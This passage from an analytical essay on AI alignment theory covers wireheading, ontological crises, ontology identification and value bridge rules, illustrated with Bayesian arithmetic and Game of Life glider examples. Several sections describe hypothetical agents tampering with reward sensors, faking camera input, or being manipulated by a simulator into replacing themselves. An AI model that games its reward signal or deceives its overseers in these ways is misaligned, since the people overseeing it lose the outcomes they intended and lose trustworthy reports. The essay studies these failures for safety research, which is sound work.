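where $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs. The delusion has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to create one. But a reward sensor is a physical object too, and a utility function can be about the sensor. If the engineers' function reads the number on a production counter in the factory, it scores a physical state, and the agent will do best by tampering with the counter.

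For Everitt and Hutter, the main drawback is that somebody has to write the utility function by hand, usually in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which the designers may not understand if it is a neural network. Hibbard was aware of this problem. Designers can state a chess agent's goal in terms of its environment because they know that environment completely, but they know only some of the physical world. Hibbard therefore suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and letting an algorithm match it to something in the learned model. He assumes that such an algorithm exists and admits that it may find no match. In the toy example, "the variable that is not observed" is easy to match because there are only three variables.

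Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the method needs an accurate model but replies that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer to the worry about false beliefs, but it doesn't help if the agent's model is excellent and its designers can't say which part of it represents paperclips.

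### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is much more clearly defined than making paperclips, since people can argue about whether a bent piece of wire is a paperclip. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to (shares electrons with) four other carbon atoms. To remove other difficulties, the entry assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, that its processor is separate from the world, and that there are no other agents like it. Even with these assumptions, nobody knows how to write a program for this agent.

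One obstacle is that the designers may not know the true basic physics. They can define carbon as atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and protons as particles made of quarks. If quarks turn out to consist of something else, the definition ends in a term that isn't basic in the correct theory. Chemists could say what carbon was long before anyone had heard of quarks. It should be possible to tell an agent what carbon is without settling what quarks are, but it is hard to do this in a program.

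The designers also don't know how the agent will represent the physics. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its webcam data. The designers can interpret a program's output, because it has to match that data, but they have no general method for interpreting anything else in the program. A successful program might contain a map of every atom in the room, in a format that nobody has seen before. It might also work like Mu's simulation, with a civilisation inside it that has chosen to predict AIXI's webcam data. According to Arbital, the utility function would then have to find the civilisation in the program, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond. Even this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in AIXI's own world.

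In practice, the problem of representation would probably come up first. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep finding more efficient ways to organise these models. Any such reorganisation could move or remove the item the designers had labelled "diamond". Arbital predicts that this will happen well before the agent discovers any new physics.

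A commenter on the entry thinks the whole problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agrees is hopeless for more complicated goals. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could use the same mechanism again after a change of theory. This seems right about where to look for a solution, but the mechanism would still have to find the diamonds in every theory the agent might adopt. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

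### AIXI-atomic

The designers could try to eliminate the representation problem by choosing the representation themselves. In the thought experiment that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, roughly as a physicist in 1900 might have imagined it. Each atom is an entry in a list, which records its type (6 for carbon) and the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the entries of type 6 that are bound to exactly four others of type 6. The designers also supply a fixed observation bridge rule, which turns simulated light falling on the webcam into pixels.

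This agent weights the atomic universes by simplicity, updates the weights by Bayes's rule, predicts how many diamond-bound carbon atoms each action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. In a universe of classical atoms, it should make a lot of diamond.

In a universe like ours, AIXI-atomic sooner or later sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would carry on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't reach this conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the data is a universe in which an enormous computer of this kind controls what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic comes to believe this and tries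 to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what it would do, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

More experiments wouldn't help. A computer made of atoms can produce any stream of pixels that a program can produce, so some atomic hypothesis will fit whatever the agent sees. The agent's predictions may be very good, and engineers who checked only those would find nothing wrong with it.

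Arbital also describes the failure as one of values, saying that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of "fundamental" carbon. The arithmetic bears this out. Divide the expected utility of an action $a$ into a part from atomic universes and a part from quantum ones:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{atomic}} P(h)\,U(h,a) \;+\; \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{quantum}} P(h)\,U(h,a)$$

For AIXI-atomic, every $P(h)$ in the second sum is zero, so the sum vanishes. Suppose a second agent believes in quantum physics but gives every outcome in a quantum universe the same utility $c$. Its second sum is $c$ times the total probability of the quantum universes whatever it does, so the sum doesn't affect which action is best. The two agents therefore behave identically. Even if the second agent is almost certain of quantum physics and gives classical atoms only a one-in-a-billion chance, it chooses its actions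 entirely by their outcomes in the classical universes.

Designers today would start from quantum fields. But physicists have had quantum field theory for only about a century, and an agent better at physics than its designers could well find something more fundamental.

### When the utility function loses its input

De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It occurs when an agent's utility function refers to the states or objects of one ontology, and the agent adopts another in which the function is no longer well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory, atoms are not among the theory's basic objects and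 may not appear in it at all.

The designers have specified a function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, where $O_0$ is the set of states in the old ontology. The new theory has a different set of states, $O_1$. For a state $s$ in $O_1$, $U(s)$ is undefined, so the agent can't calculate an expected utility from it and can't plan. A real program's behavior would then depend on how its programmers handled missing values. If they made it return zero for these states, the agent would ignore every world described by the new theory, as AIXI-atomic does.

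The word "crisis" fits an agent that holds one theory at a time, because its ontology changes suddenly. An agent like AIXI considers all its hypotheses from the start, so a utility function written for only one ontology is already incomplete. Evidence only shifts probability towards the hypotheses that the utility function doesn't cover. De Blanc expects that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies, and that some automatic procedure would translate the utility function into all of them before anyone switched the agent on.

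This is a different failure from wireheading. The agent with the delusion box can score every outcome, but its designers don't like the outcomes that score well. An agent in an ontological crisis may have accurate sensors and exactly the goal its designers intended, and still be unable to tell whether one future is better than another. The simplest fix for each problem causes the other. De Blanc points out that a utility function over percepts avoids ontological crises because the set of possible percepts is the same under every theory. He rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

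A crisis also differs from ordinary uncertainty about facts. Suppose the sealed warehouse is equally likely to hold 10,000 paperclips or none. An agent that values each paperclip at 1 gives the warehouse an expected utility of 5,000, and it can find out how many there are by opening the door. In a crisis, the agent may know every fact and still not know how its goal applies. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds. An agent whose goal dates from before the discovery of neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts towards the amount of diamond, and it can't find the answer by measuring anything. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree about everything in a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much its life matters.

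De Blanc suggests that designers might merge the two kinds of uncertainty by writing a single large model, giving utilities for some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest. This would be tidier, but the agent would still need a rule for generalising, and different rules would lead it to value carbon-14 differently.

### Soares's formal statement

Solomonoff and Hutter each posed a precise problem by describing an ideal agent that solves it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, looks for equally precise statements of two problems that face an agent inside the world: inferring what kind of universe it is part of, and achieving goals there. A full statement of the second has to specify which environments the agent might face, how to score it in each, and how much weight each environment gets. For Hutter's setting, Shane Legg and Hutter had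 already combined these in a measure of intelligence:

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

Here $M$ is an environment written as a program, $\langle M \rangle$ is its length in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward agent $A$ collects in $M$.

This measure doesn't fit an agent inside the world, because its environments are Cartesian, with the agent outside them. Soares describes a game in which a box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation that opens the box and wins all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. No program $M$ can represent this game, because $M$ responds only to the agent's actions, not to the heat its hardware gives off while it calculates. The problem of inferring the universe has a related difficulty. If a Solomonoff inductor considers only environments that take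 at most $t$ steps per turn, it needs more than $t$ steps to go through them all. Any world that contains it must also take more than $t$ steps, so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

The measure also rewards the wrong skill, because Soares argues that a high value of $LH$ shows great skill at taking control of the reward channel. If the reward depends on smiling faces in a video stream, a high-scoring agent will probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Better sensors only make a good fake harder to produce, and designers are bad at foreseeing what fakes are possible. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

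Soares therefore wants to score what happens in the environment, with diamond as the test case. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four others, added up over time. In Hutter's setting, the complete record of an environment is the program $M$ together with the history $h_t$ of actions and observations up to each time $t$. One can then write the score as

$$D_M(A) = \sum_{t} N(M, h_t)$$

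where $N$ is the number of such carbon atoms at time $t$. Replacing $R_M$ with $D_M$ in Legg and Hutter's formula would give a measure of how good an agent is at making diamond, if anyone could define $N$. It has to take an arbitrary program, find the part that stands for atoms, and count the right ones. Soares calls this task ontology identification.

Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has a part that roughly corresponds to atoms, just as a model that describes the world in terms of atoms has a part that corresponds to water. But the match may be convoluted and full of edge cases, and $N$ has to work even for physics that nobody has anticipated. Soares offers no candidate for $N$ and refers readers to de Blanc's paper for a preliminary attempt at translating goals between ontologies.

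## Why the map from physics to paperclips is another bridge rule

Soares's function $N$ would have to find the diamonds in any program, and nobody knows how to write it. Kosoy and Appel consider a less ambitious arrangement, in which each hypothesis includes its own translation into the terms of the goal. A theory of quantum fields would include a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, and a theory of vibrating strings would include a different rule. They reject it in one dense paragraph of their 2021 article, and most of their case against goals about physical states depends on that paragraph.

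### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each hypothesis describes the world with its own set of physical states, $\Phi$.
2. The agent's goal scores the states of one fixed ontology, $\Phi_0$.
3. So each hypothesis needs a map $\nu: \Phi \to \Phi_0$ before the goal can apply to it.
4. This map has the same form as an observation bridge rule, and a similar description length.
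5. So it brings the difficulties of observation bridge rules with it.

Premise 1 comes from how Kosoy and Appel set up their theory. A member of $\Phi$ is a complete state or history of the universe, and a hypothesis may use any set of these. The examples in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision of the theory, include the set of all histories of an $N$ by $N$ grid of on-off cells over $T$ moments, which has $2^{TN^2}$ members, and the set of all histories of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect, played $T$ times. A ten-by-ten grid over ten moments has $2^{1000}$ histories, and ten rounds of the game have about a million. A function that scores grid histories has no value for a history of the game. The sets can also differ without exotic physics. Kosoy told Filan that one can describe the ways the universe could be in terms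 of tennis balls, people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields.

The reason for premise 2 is that the designers have to write the goal in terms they understand. They can define a paperclip in terms of wire, bends and stiffness, but not in terms of a theory that nobody has discovered yet. De Blanc also assumes that a programmer picks one concrete ontology by hand and writes the utility function for it. Kosoy and Appel call this the "axiological" ontology, after axiology, the philosophical theory of value. For the paperclip factory, a state in $\Phi_0$ might be a list of every solid object in the world, with its material, shape, position and colour.

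Once each hypothesis $h$ has a map $\nu_h$, the agent can calculate the expected utility of an action $a$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h) \sum_{x \in \Phi_h} P_h(x \mid a)\, u(\nu_h(x))$$

Here $u$ counts the paperclips in a state of $\Phi_0$ and is the same under every hypothesis, so only $\nu_h$ has to account for differences in physics.

The maps don't all have to be written from scratch. If a theory of atoms is a more detailed version of a theory of solid objects, there is a map $t$ from each arrangement of atoms $x$ to the objects it makes up. An agent that already has a $\nu$ for the objects can use $\nu(t(x))$ for the atoms, which adds only the length of $t$. But most programs in a simplicity prior are not more detailed versions of anything the designers know.

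Kosoy and Appel assert premise 4 more than they argue for it. They call $\nu$ "essentially a bridge rule, carrying with it all the problems of bridge rules". This is clearly right about its form, because $\nu$ and a bridge rule both take a state of a physical theory and return something the theory has no term for. Kosoy gave Filan a reason to think that $\nu$ is also long: people don't value quarks, and "the things you care about are some complex macroscopic thingys". A rule for paperclips has to specify which field values make up a solid, which solids are pieces of wire, and which pieces of wire are bent to hold paper.

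However, the 330 or so bits that specify where and when a sensor is have no counterpart in $\nu$, because a paperclip counts wherever it is. In the toy universe with a row of a thousand cells, an agent that wants as many black cells as possible needs only an instruction to count the black cells, without naming any of them. So $\nu$ is long for paperclips but very short for a goal stated in terms close to the basic physics.

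Because the map from physics to paperclips has no address, some problems of bridge rules don't carry over to it. A Cartesian agent has to rule out that it is a clump of dust, because its bridge could start from any clump, but a map that finds paperclips everywhere doesn't single out any object as the agent. The map also doesn't affect whether the agent can count its own existence as evidence for a theory. The problems that do carry over come from having a long piece of code inside the hypothesis.

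### What a long map does to the agent's beliefs

Suppose the designers have already removed the observation bridge rule in the way Kosoy and Appel propose. The agent knows its own source code and tests a hypothesis by looking for places where the universe would run that code. Any remaining bridge penalty then comes from $\nu$.

Suppose the laws of quantum field theory take 500 bits and the map from fields to paperclips takes 400. A rival theory treats solid objects as basic and has a long list of laws about how they bend, rust and break. Its laws take 700 bits, but its map takes only 20, because paperclips are already on its list of objects. The rival is 180 bits shorter in total, so it starts out $2^{180}$ times as probable, although its physics is worse. Cai had the same problem when a shorter account of its eyesight could make up for more complicated laws. The agent can recover here, since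 the rival will make bad predictions sooner or later. But an agent built to make diamonds would have a different $\nu$ and so a different bias, which means it could disagree with the paperclip agent about physics even if both had identical cameras and evidence.

Kosoy and Appel give an example that parallels the towel over the camera. Once a hypothesis includes code that lists the paperclips and their colours, it takes very few extra bits to add an exception such as "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles in value", because the program only has to check the colour of each paperclip on the list. If the whole exception takes 20 bits, this variant has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Without $\nu$, the exception would first have to define a paperclip in terms of fields, which takes another 400 bits on the figures above.

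A millionth may be enough to change what the agent does. If the agent expects to make 10 billion paperclips in future, and expects the change in physics to prevent all of them, then painting the last grey paperclip red reduces the expected number of paperclips by roughly 9,500. The agent would make some effort to keep that one paperclip grey. Other variants make red paint beneficial, but the two effects might not cancel out.

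In one respect this is worse than the towel, because a towel lands on a camera by accident and the agent may never encounter one. The events that $\nu$ makes easy to describe are the ones the agent is working towards, such as a full tray or the millionth paperclip, so its strangest doubts would be about what happens when it succeeds. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the original difficulty with the camera the "problem of privilege" and names it as the main motivation for Kosoy and Appel's theory. They would have reason to reject a rule that gives paperclips the same privilege they had removed from pixels.

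The simulation argument also applies here. Mu previously wrote camera pixels into the electron spins of its universe to deceive Kappa. It can now use the spins to encode a world in the format of $\Phi_0$, as a list of solid objects with their materials, shapes and colours, including billions of paperclips. A very short $\nu$ can read the spins in order and return the list. Under this hypothesis, Mu's universe is full of paperclips even if it contains no bent wire.

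If Mu's laws take 560 bits and the rule for reading the spins takes 40, the false hypothesis has 600 bits and the true one has 900. The false one is favoured by

$$\frac{2^{-600}}{2^{-900}} = 2^{300} \approx 10^{90}$$

If $\nu$ didn't count towards the length, the true hypothesis would have 500 bits against 560 and would be favoured by a factor of $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. The bit counts are made up, but they illustrate how a penalty on $\nu$ can reverse a comparison that would have come out correctly based on the laws of physics alone.

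A fixed picture wouldn't help Mu, because it would add the same number of paperclips to every action and so wouldn't affect the agent's choice. Mu has to make the picture depend on what the agent does. For instance, the list could fill up with paperclips if the agent replaces itself with a program that Mu has chosen, and stay empty if it doesn't. Mu also has to know the format of $\Phi_0$, which it didn't need for the attack through the camera. This is probably a small obstacle, since Mu has to run the agent's code anyway, and that code includes the utility function.

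### Three ways to supply the map

Premise 3 says that each hypothesis needs a map, but it leaves open where the map comes from.

If every hypothesis carries its own $\nu$, as in the arrangement Kosoy and Appel argue against, the agent can consider any physics, but the designers lose control of the goal. Although they write $u$, the lengths of programs in some programming language determine what $u$ is about. Take a universe with a row of three cells, each black or white, and a goal that only distinguishes "paperclip" from "no paperclip". The universe has eight states, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible maps, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The shortest are probably the two constant maps, on which every state contains a paperclip or none does. These are harmless, because they give all actions the same score. Next come maps like "there is a paperclip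 if the left-hand cell is black". If the designers meant "exactly two cells are black, and they are neighbours", their map needs a longer program and gets less weight.

The designers could instead write one recogniser $R$ that takes any hypothesis and any of its states and returns the corresponding state of $\Phi_0$. Every hypothesis then uses the same $R$, so its length cancels out of the odds between any two hypotheses:

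$$\frac{2^{-\ell(h_1)-\ell(R)}}{2^{-\ell(h_2)-\ell(R)}} = \frac{2^{-\ell(h_1)}}{2^{-\ell(h_2)}}$$

A billion-bit recogniser would not affect the agent's beliefs. Mu would lose the 360 bits it had saved through its shorter map. If the designers also prevent the laws of a hypothesised universe from calling $R$ as a subroutine, the exception about red paperclips will again take many bits to specify.

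This would be the best of the available solutions if anyone could write $R$, but $R$ is Soares's $N$ with paperclips in place of diamonds. It would have to work even on Mu's universe, where it must not count a complete and accurate description of a billion paperclips, encoded in a row of spins, as a billion paperclips.

A learning algorithm could perhaps find $R$ from examples that people have labelled, with a preference for short programs to keep it from memorising the labels. A reader of *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* pointed out that a strong preference for simplicity can rule out an honest "reporter", a program that translates an AI's internal model into answers to people's questions. If the model is very large and sophisticated, an honest translation may have to be long. Another question in the same discussion was where such an algorithm would get its knowledge of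 human values if its examples were all answers to objective questions. One suggestion was that this knowledge comes from the assumption that there is a true boundary between the cases. That seems insufficient, because assuming that a boundary exists doesn't determine where it is.

The third option is to admit only hypotheses in an ontology that the designers know, such as the numbered list of atoms in Arbital's diamond example. A single short $\nu$ then works for every hypothesis. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* notes that fixing the ontology and the bridges in this way skips most of the problem of naturalized induction, which is how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it. But, as with AIXI-atomic, if the real world isn't in the permitted ontology, the agent can never believe the truth about it.

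Designers can reduce this drawback by permitting a wider range of theories. De Blanc suggests that a programmer might specify the ontologies concisely as a parametric family, a set of theories that differ only in the values of certain quantities. One example is all universes of point particles, with the number of dimensions and the particles' masses and charges left open. One $\nu$ with the same quantities left open could serve the whole family. But someone has to decide in advance which features of physics may vary. A physicist in 1850 would probably have left the masses open but would not have thought to leave open whether a particle has a definite position.

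### Data do not test the map

Kosoy and Appel present $\nu$ as the analogue of an observation bridge rule. They don't discuss a difference between the two that follows directly from Bayes's rule and makes $\nu$ more dangerous.

If an observation bridge rule is wrong, the camera will sooner or later show something that the rule didn't predict. A value bridge rule predicts nothing. Let $g$ be the part of a hypothesis that determines what the agent observes, and let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be two maps that could go with it. Both combinations give the same probability $P(D \mid g)$ to any data $D$, so this term cancels:

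$$\frac{P(g, \nu_1 \mid D)}{P(g, \nu_2 \mid D)} = \frac{2^{-\ell(\nu_1)}\, P(D \mid g)}{2^{-\ell(\nu_2)}\, P(D \mid g)} = 2^{\,\ell(\nu_2)-\ell(\nu_1)}$$

The odds between the maps stay where the prior put them, however long the agent lives.

For example, let the right map count bent wires that hold paper, and let a wrong map, 10 bits shorter, count ink drawings of paperclips. The wrong map is favoured by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. The agent has to choose between two actions. Action P runs the wire machine and yields 100 paperclips under the right map and none under the wrong one. Action Q prints a single drawing, which yields nothing under the right map and 1 under the wrong one. The expected values are

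$$EU(P) = \frac{1}{1025}\times 100 \approx 0.098, \qquad EU(Q) = \frac{1024}{1025}\times 1 \approx 0.999$$

The agent prints the drawing, and its choice would not change with time. It chooses action P only when the odds against the right map are below 100 to 1. A difference of six bits would make the odds 64 to 1, so the agent would still choose P, but seven bits make them 128 to 1, which is enough to make it choose Q.

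With an observation bridge rule, a 10-bit disadvantage is trivial, because a few camera frames can make up for it. An agent can therefore learn its bridge rule, which was a serious objection to Kosoy and Appel's case against Cartesian agents. That objection relies on a limit on the agent's total surprise, but the limit doesn't help correct $\nu$, because an agent that uses the wrong $\nu$ needn't be surprised by anything. It may predict every frame from the factory correctly while it fills the warehouse with drawings.

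Telling the agent that drawings are not paperclips would not help either. The agent would treat the engineers' words as more data, and because the engineers' brains are part of the world that $g$ describes, both hypotheses predict those words with the same probability. The agent can know exactly what the engineers mean by "paperclip" and still give the drawings 1,024 times the weight, because nothing in its design connects what the engineers say to the choice of $\nu$.

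This also makes Mu's task easier. Mu still has to give the simulated agent the right camera frames, but the picture in the spins can disagree with those frames from the start. The camera may show an empty tray while the picture contains a billion paperclips, and the agent won't treat this as a contradiction. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can never falsify predictions about what would have happened if it had acted differently. With a false $\nu$, the agent also can't falsify what the hypothesis implies about the actions it does take.

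Evidence can still affect the maps indirectly. If two theories of physics come with different maps, evidence that shifts weight between the theories also shifts weight between the maps. Evidence can also refute a theory whose laws mention paperclips. Suppose a theory has ordinary laws except that the fine-structure constant changes when every paperclip is red. If every paperclip is red and the constant hasn't changed, that theory is false. But the evidence rules out only the exception, and the same $\nu$ survives in the version with ordinary laws.

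Treating all the maps as equally likely, to avoid the bias, would leave the agent with no preferences. In the universe with three cells and 256 maps, exactly half of the maps put a paperclip in any given state. With equal weights, every state therefore has an expected value of 1/2, and so does every action. The agent can only have preferences if some maps weigh more than others. The designers have to choose these weights, because the data can't determine them and weighting the maps by simplicity gives the wrong result.

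### Whether the map should have a probability at all

A natural objection to the example of the drawings is that the agent treats $\nu$ as a factual claim when it is part of the goal. "The machine will make 100 wires" can be true or false, so it makes sense to give it a probability. "Bent wires are what counts" expresses what the designers want, so it belongs with the utility function, and nobody multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by $2^{-n}$ because the agent's utility function takes $n$ bits to write. On this view, the designers should attach the right map to each theory as part of the goal, without assigning the map a probability. The agent in the example then compares 100 paperclips with none and runs the wire machine.

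De Blanc seems to have had something like this in mind, since in his proposal the agent never has to estimate which translation is correct. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* takes a similar view of human values. It draws an analogy to the old astronomical rule of "saving the phenomena", which requires a new theory to reproduce the familiar observations. People who accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun still expected to see the Sun rise. Similarly, people who learn that the world consists of quantum fields should look for the things they valued among the fields, without first asking how probable it is that happiness is one pattern of fields and not another.

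The objection is correct when someone supplies the maps from outside the hypotheses. Their lengths then don't affect the agent's beliefs, so the bias towards theories with basic paperclips disappears, as does Mu's advantage from a short map. Kosoy and Appel's comparison with bridge rules applies in full only when $\nu$ is part of the hypothesis, which is how they describe it, and how Kosoy describes it in remarks to Filan.

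But an agent like AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses, and the designers can't write a map for each one by hand, so they need a general rule that produces the maps, which is the universal recogniser $R$ again. If they don't know how to write $R$ and instead use a rule such as "use the shortest map that fits our examples", simplicity again affects which map the agent uses. Suppose the examples don't distinguish wires from drawings. An agent that treated $\nu$ as uncertain gave the right map a probability of 1 in 1,025. An agent that follows this rule adopts the shorter map outright, so it gives no weight to a chance to make a million wires.

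Designers could also keep the probabilities and make them respond to the right evidence, for instance by stipulating that a person who sees an object will label it correctly 90 per cent of the time, where "correctly" means according to the true $\nu$. A label that fits the right map and not the wrong one then multiplies the odds by 9. Four such labels multiply them by 6,561, which turns odds of 1,024 to 1 against the right map into about 6 to 1 in its favour. The engineers' shouting would now count as evidence about the map. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the loss function among the extensions their theory still needs. But labels can't distinguish between maps that agree about every object anyone has labelled, and no observation can test the stipulation that links labels to values. If people mislabel some convincing fake every time, the agent will learn to value the fake.

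Kosoy and Appel can't object that a definition of "paperclip" is long, because their own proposal needs one too. Kosoy told Filan that a paperclip maximiser of the kind they favour must have some model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. That model could easily be as long as $\nu$. It sits in the utility function, as in the objection, so its length doesn't count against any hypothesis. Their reason for treating the two cases differently must be that a goal about physical states needs a new definition for each $\Phi$, while a goal about computations needs only one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that all agents of their kind have reward functions with the same domain. Hypotheses may differ in their physics, but each ends up as a claim about which computations the universe runs, so the designers can define a paperclip once in those terms.

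## Which parts of a hypothesis count as paperclips, and how many there are

Suppose the designers accept a value bridge rule, and its length does no harm to the agent's beliefs. The rule (the map $\nu$) still has to turn a state of the universe into a number of paperclips. It needs a standard for which patterns are paperclips, and a way to tell one paperclip from two tangled together. It should also give the same count when another program describes the same world in a different format. The Game of Life works well for testing such a rule because its complete physics fits in a few lines, whereas a factory is too complicated.

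### A recogniser for gliders

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on an endless square grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

The best-known moving pattern is the glider, which has five live cells and goes through four phases:

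```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3
. # .    # . #    . . #    # . .
. . #    . # #    # . #    . # #
# # #    . # .    . # #    # # .
```

At step 2 the shape is a mirror image of the one at step 0. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

Suppose the agent's goal is to have as many gliders as possible. A glider has four phases and can travel in four diagonal directions, so it can appear as any of 16 three-by-three patterns. An obvious recogniser slides a three-by-three window over the grid and counts the places where it matches one of the 16. This takes only a short program, and it makes "glider" seem at least as well defined as "diamond".

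But consider these six live cells on an otherwise empty grid:

```
. # . .
. . # #
# # # .
```

The three columns on the left match the glider at step 0, and the three on the right match it at step 3. The recogniser therefore counts two gliders, although they share four of their five cells. One step later it counts one, and after that none. After seven steps every cell is dead, and no glider has moved across the grid.

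The designers could require a ring of dead cells around each match, which rules out this case. It also changes the count a great deal elsewhere. In a random grid of a million cells, of which 10 per cent are live, the expected number of matches without the ring is

$$10^6 \times 16 \times 0.1^5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 105$$

The ring adds 16 cells that must all be dead, which multiplies the number by $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$ and leaves about 19. Some of these 19 will also be destroyed, since a live cell just outside the ring can disrupt the next step. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so to guarantee that a glider survives for 100 steps, the designers would need to require about 100 dead cells on every side. That requirement would exclude many gliders that would survive without it.

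Collisions also make it unclear how many gliders have existed. In Life's kickback reaction, two gliders collide and a single glider comes out, heading back the way one of them came. If the goal is the number of gliders present at the end, the answer is one. If it is the number that ever exist, the answer depends on whether the outgoing glider is an old one that has turned round, which makes two, or a new one, which makes three, and the complete history of the grid doesn't settle which it is. The designers could avoid the question by adding up the number of gliders present at every step, but then one glider that lasts a thousand steps is worth as much as a thousand gliders that last one step each.

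The recogniser also fails on patterns built at a larger scale. Enthusiasts have built metapixels, large blocks of cells that each behave like a single cell. In Brice Due's version, from 2006, a block is 2,048 cells wide and takes 35,328 steps to do what an ordinary cell does in one. Five "live" blocks in the right arrangement make a glider whose three-by-three frame covers about 38 million cells. It moves diagonally by one block every 141,312 steps. The recogniser misses this glider, but it does count the ordinary gliders that travel inside the blocks and help them work.

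Whether the giant glider should count depends on what the designers want. *Which "Life"-Like Systems Have Gliders?*, a study of rules similar to Conway's, uses the word for any small pattern that moves across the grid. This definition includes moving patterns of other shapes, and would include the giant glider if "small" were dropped. Mathematics doesn't have a standard definition yet. Martin Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, describes gliders as unaccounted for in mathematics generally, and lists how to describe one system moving through another as an open challenge.

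### Gliders as the usual cause of something

Designers could also define a glider by its effects, without specifying its shape. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rules of Life. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is live, which happens on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.

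They then train a model that predicts the sensors well. Suppose the model fills a grid at random and runs the rules of Life. The scientists search the model for an argument that explains the excess. One such argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, often nothing gets in their way, and the rules then carry them past A and B. A particular pair of firings counts as a glider if these things happened in that case. Other mechanisms, such as a machine built to fool the scientists, might cause a tiny share of the excess. To exclude them, the scientists look for any argument that explains at least 99.9 per cent of the correlation without covering the case at hand. If they find one, they treat the case as suspect.

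This method settles some cases that matching shapes cannot. If a glider passes A and hits debris, and the collision sends a new glider on to B, ARC would not count the pair of firings as a glider. A glider that starts to fall apart and then recovers by hitting a second piece of debris probably doesn't count either. But in its basic form the method also rejects a real glider from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, because that glider did not arise by chance in the starting grid. ARC hopes to fix this by looking for the latest common cause of the two firings, but is not sure this will work.

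The post applies the same idea to a strawberry on a plate. An atom-for-atom replica wouldn't count, because its colour, seeds and flavour go together for an unusual reason, namely that a machine copied them. Christiano first thought this was a bug, then decided it was the right behaviour, since people wouldn't want an AI to move them across town by killing them and assembling a copy. It is less clearly right for paperclips, because the factory owner doesn't mind how a paperclip is made, and if an agent invents a new way of making them, its products might not count.

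### The same history in two formats

So far the recogniser has been able to look at the grid directly. An agent's hypothesis is a program, though, and what the recogniser gets is the program's memory. Take two programs that run the Game of Life from the same starting pattern. Program A stores the grid as it is. Program B stores each row one place further to the right than the row above, and allows for the shift when it looks up a cell's neighbours. If anyone asks whether a particular cell is live at a particular step, both programs give the same answer. Here is one glider in both memories:

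```
program A      program B
. # . . .      . # . . .
. . # . .      . . . # .
# # # . .      . . # # #
```

All 16 pictures of a glider become four columns wide in B's memory, so the recogniser never finds one there. But it does find a glider in the following case, where the grid really contains an L with its corner missing:

```
program A      program B
. . . # .      . . . # .
. . . # .      . . . . #
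# # # . .      . . # # #
```

A designer who settled every borderline case in A's format would still get the wrong count in B's. The two programs produce the same state for every cell at every step, so the agent can't tell them apart by observation, just as it can't tell the map for wires from the map for drawings. If the agent gives B some weight and broken Ls are much easier to make than gliders, it may well fill the grid with broken Ls.

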